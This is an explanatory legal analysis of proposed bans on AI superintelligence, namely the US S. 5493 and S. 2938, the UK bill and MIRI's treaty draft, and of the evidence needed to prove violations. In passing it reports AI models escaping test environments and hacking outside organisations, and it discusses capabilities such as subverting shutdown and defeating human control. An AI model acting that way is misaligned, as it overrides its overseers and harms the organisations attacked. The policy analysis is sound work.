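# Legal standards for restricting AI development and the evidence needed to prove a violation

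## What has to be settled before a limit on AI development can be enforced?

A limit on AI development is a legal rule that forbids building AI systems beyond some level of ability, or taking steps that would lead there. Those who want one are mostly worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks, because they doubt that anyone could control it. Their best-known appeal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. The statement, which has 71,390 signatures according to the institute's website, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in".

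The organisers kept the Statement short to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the Statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures and says it is not a ban "in the usual sense". It would therefore be unfair to fault the Statement as legal drafting, but an official who had to enforce it as written would almost immediately be unable to proceed.

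Before a prohibition on superintelligence can be enforced, it has to be clear which systems it covers. The institute's website describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's definition has "most" in place of "essentially all", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". A model that easily beats every living person at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks would meet Hardin's definition but not the website's, and Bloomberg's wording is too vague to determine whether it qualifies. None of the three lists the tasks or explains how to score them.

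The word "superintelligence" alone will not settle what a statute restricts. Courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its widely shared ordinary meaning, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, points out, and experts may mean something else by it. In September 2026 President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" in government documents in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If the term is used that broadly, a statute that doesn't define it could cover ordinary AI software such as spam filters.

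The Statement leaves the forbidden act equally undefined. "Development" might begin when a company buys chips, starts a training run, publishes a better training method, or modifies somebody else's model, and it is unclear whether the company must be aiming at superintelligence. The Statement also names no one to decide when scientists agree or when the public supports going ahead. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety, but it is unclear whether 64% in favour of going ahead would count as "strong" buy-in. Officials would have to prove a violation before a superintelligence is built, so the evidence must concern something earlier, which the Statement does not specify.

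### What a speeding case contains

Lawyers have names for these missing parts, and a speeding case contains nearly all of them. Suppose a roadside camera records a car at 41 miles an hour where the limit is 30. To convict the driver, a prosecutor has to prove that this person was driving, that the vehicle was a motor vehicle, that the limit on that road was 30, and that the car was going faster. Each of these is an element of the offence. If the prosecutor cannot prove every element, the case fails, even if the person drove badly.

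Many offences also require a particular state of mind, called the mental element. It may be purpose (the person wanted the result), knowledge, recklessness (the person saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway) or negligence (a careful person would have seen the risk). Speeding is normally a strict liability offence, which means it has no mental element, so a driver who misread the speedometer is as guilty as one who was racing.

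The burden of proof lies on the prosecutor, who loses if the evidence is insufficient. A driver who shows that a speed camera was faulty does not also have to prove the true speed. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In a criminal trial it is "beyond reasonable doubt", and in a civil one it is usually "more likely than not". Legislators can make the prosecutor's task easier with a presumption, a rule that treats one fact as established once another is proved. Speed cameras often record a number plate but not the driver's face, so many camera laws presume that the registered owner was driving unless the owner shows otherwise. Drafters of AI laws have a similar reason to want presumptions, because an AI company holds nearly all the records of its own work.

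A speed limit of 30 is a proxy for danger. Legislators want to prevent injuries, and the danger on a given day depends on rain, traffic and the driver. The offence of dangerous driving targets the danger directly, so a court has to compare what the driver did with what a competent driver would have done. A fixed limit avoids that comparison, but it penalises some harmless drivers and misses some dangerous ones.

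*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban on AI needs numerical thresholds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks.) Some proposals would forbid any AI that could lead to human extinction. The post objects that such a rule cannot operate until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. That objection is too broad as stated, since courts convict dangerous drivers who hit nobody. But courts can do so because long experience has shown how crashes happen. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so a trial about whether a given system "could cause extinction" would turn into a dispute between experts over an event without precedent. The post's practical advice therefore still holds, which is to forbid a precursor,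 meaning an earlier capability, input or activity that somebody can observe.

### Prosecutors, regulators and other states

The same forbidden act can lead to criminal, civil or administrative proceedings. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the penalty may be prison, and the standard of proof is highest. In a civil case, a public authority or an injured person sues for money or for a court order to stop the act. In administrative enforcement, an agency finds the breach itself under its statutory powers and fines the company or withdraws its licence. The company can usually appeal to a court.

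*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* cites American export control as a field where supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. That is right for the administrative fines, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter broke the rules wilfully. The difference matters for AI because the post calls for both strict liability and penalties too heavy for a company to write off as a business cost, and legislators rarely attach long prison terms to innocent mistakes. The post cites the European Union's AI Act as an example to avoid. The Act bans selling and using certain systems but leaves companies free to build them in-house, and it relies mainly on fines.

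Everything so far assumes a state with courts and police, which an agreement between states lacks. International courts can generally hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and in practice each government decides for itself whether another has cheated and how to respond. Gathering and checking evidence for that purpose is called verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, shows what the Statement's prohibition could look like between states. It assumes that the United States and China do not trust each other, so it aims to let each side check the other to its own satisfaction. This test differs from a judge's, because a satellite image or an intercepted message might convince a government without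 ever reaching a courtroom. Most treaties also need domestic law behind them, because a company in Shanghai or San Francisco answers to its own state's statutes. An international limit on AI would therefore have to work both between states and within them.

### How developers build and test a model

Whatever the forum, the evidence will come from how developers make AI. A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called model weights, which a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output. Computers, rather than people, set these weights during training, by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights little by little so that its predictions improve. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and they stress that the resulting model's workings are mostly opaque to people. An inspector with a complete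 copy of the weights therefore cannot look up what the model is able to do, the way an engineer can read the load a bridge will bear from its drawings.

After the main training run, developers train the model further on selected material, such as exemplary answers or tasks that a program can score automatically. This stage, called post-training, turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out long jobs. It has often needed much less computing than the main run, and it can greatly change a model's abilities. A company may also post-train weights it got from someone else. If a statute only forbids "training" a system above some size, a court will have to decide whether that company has trained one.

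Computing, or compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that training consists of. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can plausibly perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 317 years to do this training, and 4,000 chips would need about a month. Work on that scale leaves traces in purchases, buildings and electricity bills, which is why so many proposals start from compute.

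A capability evaluation tests what a finished model can do under stated conditions, and those conditions can change the result. A model that fails to break into a computer when a tester asks once may succeed with a better prompt, the right software tools and a hundred attempts. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A failed test may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it.

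### Inputs, capabilities and activities

A law can define the limit by what goes into a system, what the system can do when tested, or what people do when they work on it.

Limits on inputs come closest to the speed limit. The usual input is compute, measured in operations. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can know before starting whether a planned run will cross the line, and an outsider may be able to check afterwards. However, Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models of a given training size more capable every year, so a fixed limit permits increasingly capable models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes a similar problem with American export rules in the 1990s, which set the line for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise it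 six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. The LessWrong lawyer prefers to compare AI with nuclear material, where the figures are 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors use these amounts to judge how much missing material would matter, and a state does not become free to make a bomb by staying below them. The more important difference is that a training run of 10²⁴ operations becomes more dangerous as algorithms and data improve, while eight kilograms of plutonium are no more dangerous now than they were fifty years ago.

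Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the harm, and they do not become outdated when training becomes more efficient. The lawyer's examples, which the post offers only as illustrations, are a system's ability to replicate itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically. Apart from forecasts, however, a developer learns what a model can do by building and testing it, and by then the developer may already have broken the law. A drafter who chooses this kind of threshold has to decide whether to punish a company that was honestly surprised or to impose a duty that applies earlier, such as testing at intervals during training and stopping when a warning sign appears.

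The remaining option is to forbid an activity, such as research that would let AI systems carry out AI research themselves. Such a ban can apply before a finished model exists. Scher and colleagues want research restrictions alongside their compute limit because better algorithms would otherwise keep raising what developers can do with the compute that remains legal. The evidence for a violation is plans, code, messages and staff testimony, and the main difficulty is telling forbidden work from ordinary work. For example, an engineer who uses an AI model to find a bug in training software is automating AI research in a small way.

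Drafters can combine the three. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the bill now before the UK Parliament, does this, calling them precursor "resources", "skills" and "accelerants".

These choices became practical in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the two houses of the US Congress on 23 and 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The same month, the MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers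 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the British government rejects a ban as the wrong approach, although more than 70 MPs and peers have asked for one.

The industry's position has shifted too. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then found that some of its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) links these incidents to calls from industry, academics and policymakers for the leading developers to slow down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for more government oversight. A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do the same needs a limit that they all interpret the same way and a way to check whether the others comply.

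## What exactly do the current bills and treaty drafts forbid?

Several groups have tried to write the rule that the *Statement on Superintelligence* left open. The American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) and the British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill are national bills, while MIRI's draft agreement would bind states. All three have much the same aim, but officials enforcing the American bill would spend a lot of time finding out what AI models can do, while inspectors under MIRI's agreement would mostly count chips and operations.

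S. 5493 is the most complicated of them because it contains three rules that a company can break separately. It permanently bans artificial superintelligence. It also bans any system that displays one of six traits the drafters treat as steps towards superintelligence. Finally, it pauses work on the largest models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules for them. A small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could violate the ban on listed traits even if it is far from superintelligent and far too small for the pause to apply.

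### How the American bill defines superintelligence

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text defines a superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A court comparing an AI system with humans needs to know which humans to use. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a competent professional, or the best person alive at each task. Language models already translate between more languages than almost any person can, so a prosecutor would win on that task under the first two readings and probably the third. The choice of reading could decide the case for tasks such as designing a bridge or running a murder inquiry. The court also needs a way to count tasks. A machine that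 beats humans at chess, go and shogi has outperformed them at three tasks if each game counts separately, but only one if board games are a single domain. Either side can hire an expert to divide the tasks in the way that favors its case.

The sponsors narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release of 23 September, the day they introduced the bill. The description in the press release uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and "most domains" instead of "a broad range of domains or tasks", and it doesn't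 mention easy modification.

The earlier wording might have covered a model that was about as good as a typical accountant, translator and programmer, since such a model would match people across a fairly broad range of work. The later wording covers only models that outperform people across a majority of work. This is a large change, and it probably takes some existing models out of the main ban.

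Dropping the words about modification has more effect on evidence. If the law covers systems that can easily be modified into illegal ones, a prosecutor may rely on a version that government testers produced after a week's work. If it covers only the system as built, the company can answer that the testers made the illegal system themselves. But the earlier wording would also have been hard to apply, because "easily" depends on who makes the modification. A change that takes a team at OpenAI an afternoon may be beyond a firm with five engineers.

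The test about disempowering humanity also changed. The 3 September summary included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" among the ways of doing so. The later release keeps overthrowing, drops undermining, and adds the destruction of humanity. A system that floods an election with convincing forgeries could undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it, so the narrower wording excludes a good deal of political software. The remaining test is still hard to prove because nobody can run the experiment. A prosecutor would have to build the case from lesser abilities, such as breaking into military networks or manipulating officials, and persuade a jury that together they amount to the ability to overthrow the government.

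### The six precursor traits

The two definitions describe machines that may not exist yet, so the ban on precursor traits would probably matter more in the bill's early years. Del Schlangen quotes its main terms in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill's name for such a trait is "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The term refers to anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill gives a list of six traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

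The first item on the list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Reason, concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have described other abilities they want the bill to address, in looser language than a court would use. In the 23 September release, Casar mentions the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued three weeks earlier, named "subverting shutdown commands" and put systems with such abilities under the main ban. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

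The scope of the list depends on how it relates to the words "could lead to". If the six traits are the whole category, the prosecutor has to show only that the system displays one of them, because Congress has already decided that such a system could lead to superintelligence. If they are examples, the government could also charge a company over an unlisted trait, perhaps a long-lasting memory or an ability to plan over several months, but would have to persuade the court that this trait could lead to superintelligence. A defendant might also argue that even a listed trait counts only if it really could lead to superintelligence in that particular system. An AI model that speeds up the design of small speech-recognition programs would then be legal. A drafter could rule out two of these three readings with a few words.

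On its own, "could lead to" would be a weak limit, because almost any advance in computing, such as faster memory chips, could contribute to superintelligence in some way. The provision's list is more useful to an enforcer because each item describes something testers can at least try to observe. The next section covers how courts treat phrases like "could lead to."

The forbidden acts go beyond what "development" usually means. A university that has downloaded a forbidden system's weights possesses that system, even if nobody there has run it, and an investor who buys shares in a company could be funding one. An outside laboratory that receives a model to test it for the listed traits would also possess it, so testers would presumably need permission from the new department. Possession is the easiest of these acts to prove, because an investigator who finds the weights on a company's servers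 does not have to establish who trained the model or when.

The ban also creates a problem for careful companies. A developer that honestly tests its new model and finds that it can circumvent restrictions and break into computers now possesses a forbidden system. Sanders and Casar also want the new agency to "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which makes sense only if the developer may keep the model long enough for someone to repair it. Unless a company knows how long it has and whom to tell, its lawyers' safest advice is not to run the test.

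The bill also differs from its sponsors' descriptions of it. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Common Dreams also reports him as saying that it prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. According to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. The bill restricts the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate research, which a model can have even when people direct every step. Likewise, a ban on using AI to design a weapon depends on what a person did with it, whereas a ban on systems able to design one depends on a test of the model, regardless of how people use it.

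### Are existing models already illegal under the bill?

Reason argues that if the sponsors are right about the facts, the bill outlaws systems that the leading companies already run. In their release of 23 September, the sponsors complain that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both phrases closely follow traits on the list. It might be possible to dispute whether a given system "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

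A press release is not evidence of what a model can do, and American judges give a sponsor's publicity little weight when they interpret a statute. The bill's wording also differs slightly from the release's. It refers to automating the *process* of AI research and development, which a judge could read as the whole process, from choosing a question to training the improved model. A system that needs people for the difficult parts would then still be legal. But a judge could also decide that automating a substantial part of the process is enough, in which case the bill might forbid much ordinary programming software. It is unclear which reading a court would adopt.

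The companies would have more trouble with the hacking trait, because the evidence comes from their own disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins mentioned earlier. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Meta has acknowledged a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access. A prosecutor could show these disclosures to a jury and would hardly need a capability evaluation. So the objection looks correct, at least on hacking.

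When Casar introduced the bill, he said it "would immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI that develops new AI in place of people. The word "halt" suggests that he means the bill to cover current systems. People who think these systems are already dangerous will see that as a reason to pass it. But a legislator who supports the bill because its title describes a ban on superintelligence might be surprised to find that it outlaws a widely used model. At the least, the bill needs a date by which owners must modify or give up systems that were legal when they made them.

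Casar has said little to answer the objection. When a podcast interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to this bill. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a milder law, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's reply: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." In neither remark does he say what the owner of an existing model should do with it. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might win some Republican votes. He could define the term in that bill, but he would face the same question about research that AI already does.

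### The pause, the charters and the penalties

The pause covers a more simply defined category, advanced AI systems. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. At the rate given earlier, 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about ten weeks to perform that many. Training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half as many, so the model would fall below the threshold. The prosecutor has to prove the number of operations and the date, but not that the model is dangerous or capable.

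The pause starts at once and ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so its end date could be hard to determine. Large government departments always have vacancies, and people will disagree about which rules are clear. A company that resumed training in the department's second year could argue that the pause was over. A hostile president could prevent the department from enforcing the law by refusing to hire anyone, but this would also keep the pause in force for the next president. A drafter could avoid both problems by having a named official publish a notice on the day the pause ends.

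After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that each qualifying model would need approval before deployment, and that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The charter requirement would make enforcement much easier, because the government would need to show that a company trained a model above the threshold without a charter, and it keeps the list of charters itself. Officials would make the difficult judgements about danger earlier, when deciding whether to grant a charter and on what conditions. Most of the rules that engineers would have to follow every day are not in the bill, because the department has yet to write them.

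The bill would forbid superintelligence permanently, and no charter would permit it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would instead lift its prohibition once scientists and the public agreed to go ahead.

Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, and the state could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently. Sanders and Casar would apply the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. If the final text keeps that wording, prosecutors could charge a company for a failed attempt to build a superintelligence and would not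 need a finished machine as evidence.

The Los Angeles Times quotes two supporters of the bill who work at AI companies, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His outline would require risk assessments before training, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a ban on a capacity, since company records should show when a model was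 finished and when staff first used it for research. Someone would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to trigger the wait.

S. 5493 remains in committee. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could correct the wording.

### An earlier Senate bill that defines superintelligence without banning it

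The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Building a system and using it privately would not break that rule.

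The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than S. 5493 does. A system qualifies only if it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Under S. 5493, a system that beats people at most tasks is illegal even if it acts only when prompted.

A demanding definition of superintelligence does little harm in S. 2938, because no penalty depends on it. An enforcer would have to prove only that a company deployed an advanced system and had not complied with the testing programme. The text that Congress.wiki reproduces directs officials to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and to develop options for preventing or managing it, which may include nationalisation. They would have to recommend a permanent framework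 within 360 days of enactment. If they misjudged what counts as superintelligence, they would produce a poor report, whereas the same mistake under S. 5493 could send someone to prison.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel's bill defines the AI systems it would restrict by the damage they can cause, without comparing them to human intelligence. ControlAI wrote the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The central definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they do their jobs.

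Although the bill's title refers to superintelligence, its definition is closer to a dangerous-weapons law. An enforcer must prove that the system can get round or disable an authority, that the authority is a relevant one, and that the system could seriously damage national security as a result. The enforcer does not need to count the cognitive tasks the system can perform. A model that writes better novels and does better physics than any living person would not qualify for those reasons alone. A much narrower program that could shut down the computers of the police and the armed forces and keep them down might qualify, even if it could not summarise a newspaper article, because it would make those authorities ineffective and serious damage to security would be easy to show.

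This definition seems better aimed than the American comparison with human performance, because it describes what people fear. It also gives witnesses something definite to discuss. An official who runs a power grid or a court can explain how operators keep control of it, and a tester can try to take that control away in a simulation. However, while ministers, judges and generals are surely "relevant human authorities", it is less obvious whether the phrase includes the safety team at an AI company, whose attempts to shut down a model are likely to be the first that a dangerous system defeats. British courts also tend to defer to ministers about what threatens national security, so a company might find it hard to challenge the government's view on that part of the definition.

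The definition also depends on what a system "can" do, so someone has to decide under what conditions to judge it. A model with no internet connection cannot disable anything outside the room, but the same model might be able to with the connections a customer could give it. A developer will ask the court to judge the model offline, while a prosecutor will ask it to take those connections into account.

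As in the American bill, the provisions on precursors would probably apply more often than the main definition. The draft's resources, skills and accelerants correspond roughly to what goes into a system, what it can do, and what speeds up its development. The bill provides for officials to monitor and restrict them, so a company could be in breach well before it had built anything that met the main definition. British statutes usually leave such technical details to regulations, which ministers can change faster than Parliament can pass an Act. Ministers could then revise a compute limit as algorithms improve. But a company reading the bill today cannot tell where the limits will be, and a minister who dislikes the policy could set them so high that nothing is forbidden.

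Pinsent Masons notes that the bill creates criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The bill would also require the government to seek an international agreement on superintelligence, with the goal of a global ban. Companies cannot violate this requirement because it applies only to the government. If ministers did nothing, campaigners could ask a court to review their inaction, though courts are reluctant to tell a government how to conduct foreign policy.

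The bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, and few of those pass without the support of the government, which opposes a ban. The Commons set the second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November 2026. Private members' bills share a small number of Fridays each year. If MPs have not reached a bill by the end of the sitting, a single objection is enough to stop it from going forward that day.

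### The treaty drafts

The treaty drafts rely much more on numbers. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023 by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a treaty whose main provision would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. It also proposes whistleblower protections, emergency plans, and negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. To prove a breach, one state would need to show that somebody in another had trained a model with more operations than the cap allows. The treaty does not depend on an agreed definition of superintelligence.

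MIRI's agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, develops the same idea in more detail. It forbids training above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. Monitoring begins at 10²². The training limit is a tenth of the American pause's threshold, and it would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, which the American pause would have allowed.

The separate ceiling for post-training covers a company that modifies somebody else's weights, because an inspector can hold the company responsible for the post-training it did itself. However, the inspector has to be able to tell post-training apart from the training before it. A developer might try to claim both allowances by labeling the last fifth of a long run as post-training.

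The agreement also restricts hardware. Clusters of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in places that the parties know about and can monitor. At the rate used earlier, 16 H100s running continuously would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and nearly five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. This might be why the limit is so low, since someone with a cluster of that size could pass the monitoring threshold undetected but would need years to train a forbidden model. Several small clusters working together would be faster, which is one reason the agreement also has to cover research on training methods.

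An undeclared cluster is a violation even if its owner has never trained anything on it, so the evidence is much simpler. An inspector who finds 500 undeclared chips in a warehouse does not need logs, model weights or an expert on capabilities. The inspector has to identify the chips, calculate their equivalent in H100s, and show that they form a cluster that nobody declared.

The rules on research are less exact. MIRI wants to stop research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to train a large model on many small, scattered groups of computers. "Advances towards" has much the same weakness as "could lead to" in the American bill, because a mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers helps AI developers even if she didn't intend to. Under the draft, an international technical body would sort research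 into kinds that states must ban and kinds they must watch, so the parties would be enforcing a list, much as with the American precursors. American and Chinese negotiators would presumably disagree about what belongs on it.

MIRI's draft treats existing AI systems differently than S. 5493 does. MIRI wants people to keep current, safe applications, and the draft's limits on training apply to new work. A hospital could keep using a model trained years earlier with far more than 10²⁴ operations. The objection in Reason therefore applies to the compute limits only in a weaker form: most of the leading companies could not legally train replacements for the models they now sell.

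Most violations of the MIRI agreement do not depend on whether a system is a superintelligence or whether its developer intended to build one. That intent matters when states decide how strongly to respond, and the draft presumes it in some circumstances. For the ordinary rules, the parties settle the question of danger during negotiations, so inspectors do not have to defend the 10²⁴ threshold once it is agreed.

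The table below lists what an enforcer would have to prove under each rule. In a criminal case, the enforcer would also have to prove the required mental state, such as recklessness under S. 5493.

| Text and rule | Forbidden conduct | What the enforcer has to prove | Who fills in the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493: ban on superintelligence | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing it | The defendant did one of these acts, and the system either beats human performance in most domains or tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity | Courts, with the new department's advice |
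| S. 5493: precursor traits | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays one | The act and the trait; perhaps also that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence | Courts, with the new department's advice |
| S. 5493: pause, then charters | Work on advanced AI during the pause; afterwards, building or selling it without a charter | Training reached 10²⁵ operations, and either the pause was in force or the company had no charter | The new department |
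| S. 2938 | Deploying an advanced system without complying with the testing programme | The system is an advanced one, the company deployed it in interstate or foreign commerce, and it had not complied | Officials who run the programme |
| UK bill: main ban | Developing a system that meets the security definition | The system can defeat relevant human authorities and so cause serious damage to national security | Courts, probably with deference to ministers |
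| UK bill: precursors | Breaching a restriction on resources, skills or accelerants | The precursor, the restriction on it and the breach | Probably ministers, through regulations |
| 2023 treaty draft | Developing an AI system above the compute cap | The amount of compute, and which state was responsible | The negotiating states |
| MIRI: training limits | Training above 10²⁴ operations or post-training above 10²³ | The number of operations, and which stage they belong to | An international technical body |
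| MIRI: chips | Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring | The number and type of chips, that they form a cluster, and that it was unmonitored | An international technical body |
| MIRI: research | Carrying out banned research | What the researchers did, and that it falls within a banned category | An international technical body |

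## When is a prohibition too vague for a court to apply?

The American bill relies on phrases such as "most domains or tasks", "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate". A defendant facing up to 20 years in prison would almost certainly argue that these phrases do not tell people what is illegal. A judge who agrees must treat the provision as void, which can end the prosecution before a jury hears any evidence. A company might also challenge the law before anyone is prosecuted, since American courts sometimes hear such challenges as soon as a law threatens a business.

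A law is vague when people cannot tell which fact would settle a case, which is a different problem from lacking evidence of that fact. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in United States v. Williams (2008). Jurors in a murder trial often have to decide what the defendant intended. Nobody can observe intent, but the jurors know that it is the fact they must decide. By contrast, investigators with all of a company's files and unlimited time with its model might still disagree about whether the model beats people in "most domains", and more evidence would not resolve their disagreement.

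### What American courts require

The constitutional guarantee of due process requires that people be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. The law must also give police, prosecutors and judges enough guidance that they do not simply punish whomever they like. The Supreme Court explained both requirements in Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), which concerned a demonstration outside an Illinois high school. A local ordinance banned noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" lessons. The Court upheld the ordinance despite the loose phrase "tends to" because it read the ban as covering only noise that was disrupting the school or was about to, which a teacher or police officer on the spot can recognise.

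Courts tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), a shop challenged a village's licensing rule for goods "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs, and lost. The Court reasoned that businesses can read regulations before they act and can ask the authorities to clarify them. It was also more willing to accept vague wording where the penalties are civil or the law punishes only knowing violations, and less willing where a law might restrict speech. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford good lawyers, so a court would expect them to study the rules and ask about unclear ones. But S. 5493 carries long prison terms, and a ban on research could reach published papers and code, which American courts often treat as speech.

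The most important case for the AI bills is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to ten years in prison. A federal statute raised this to at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition of that term named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and ended with a catch-all for any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the judges had to decide whether that crime fell within the catch-all.

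Under earlier decisions, judges could not consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. They had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court showed the difficulty with attempted burglary, where one judge might imagine a homeowner chasing an armed burglar and a fight breaking out, while another might imagine somebody shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The statute gave judges no way to choose between these pictures and did not specify how much risk was too much. The Court thought that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but it struck down the catch-all clause because the two together left judges guessing.

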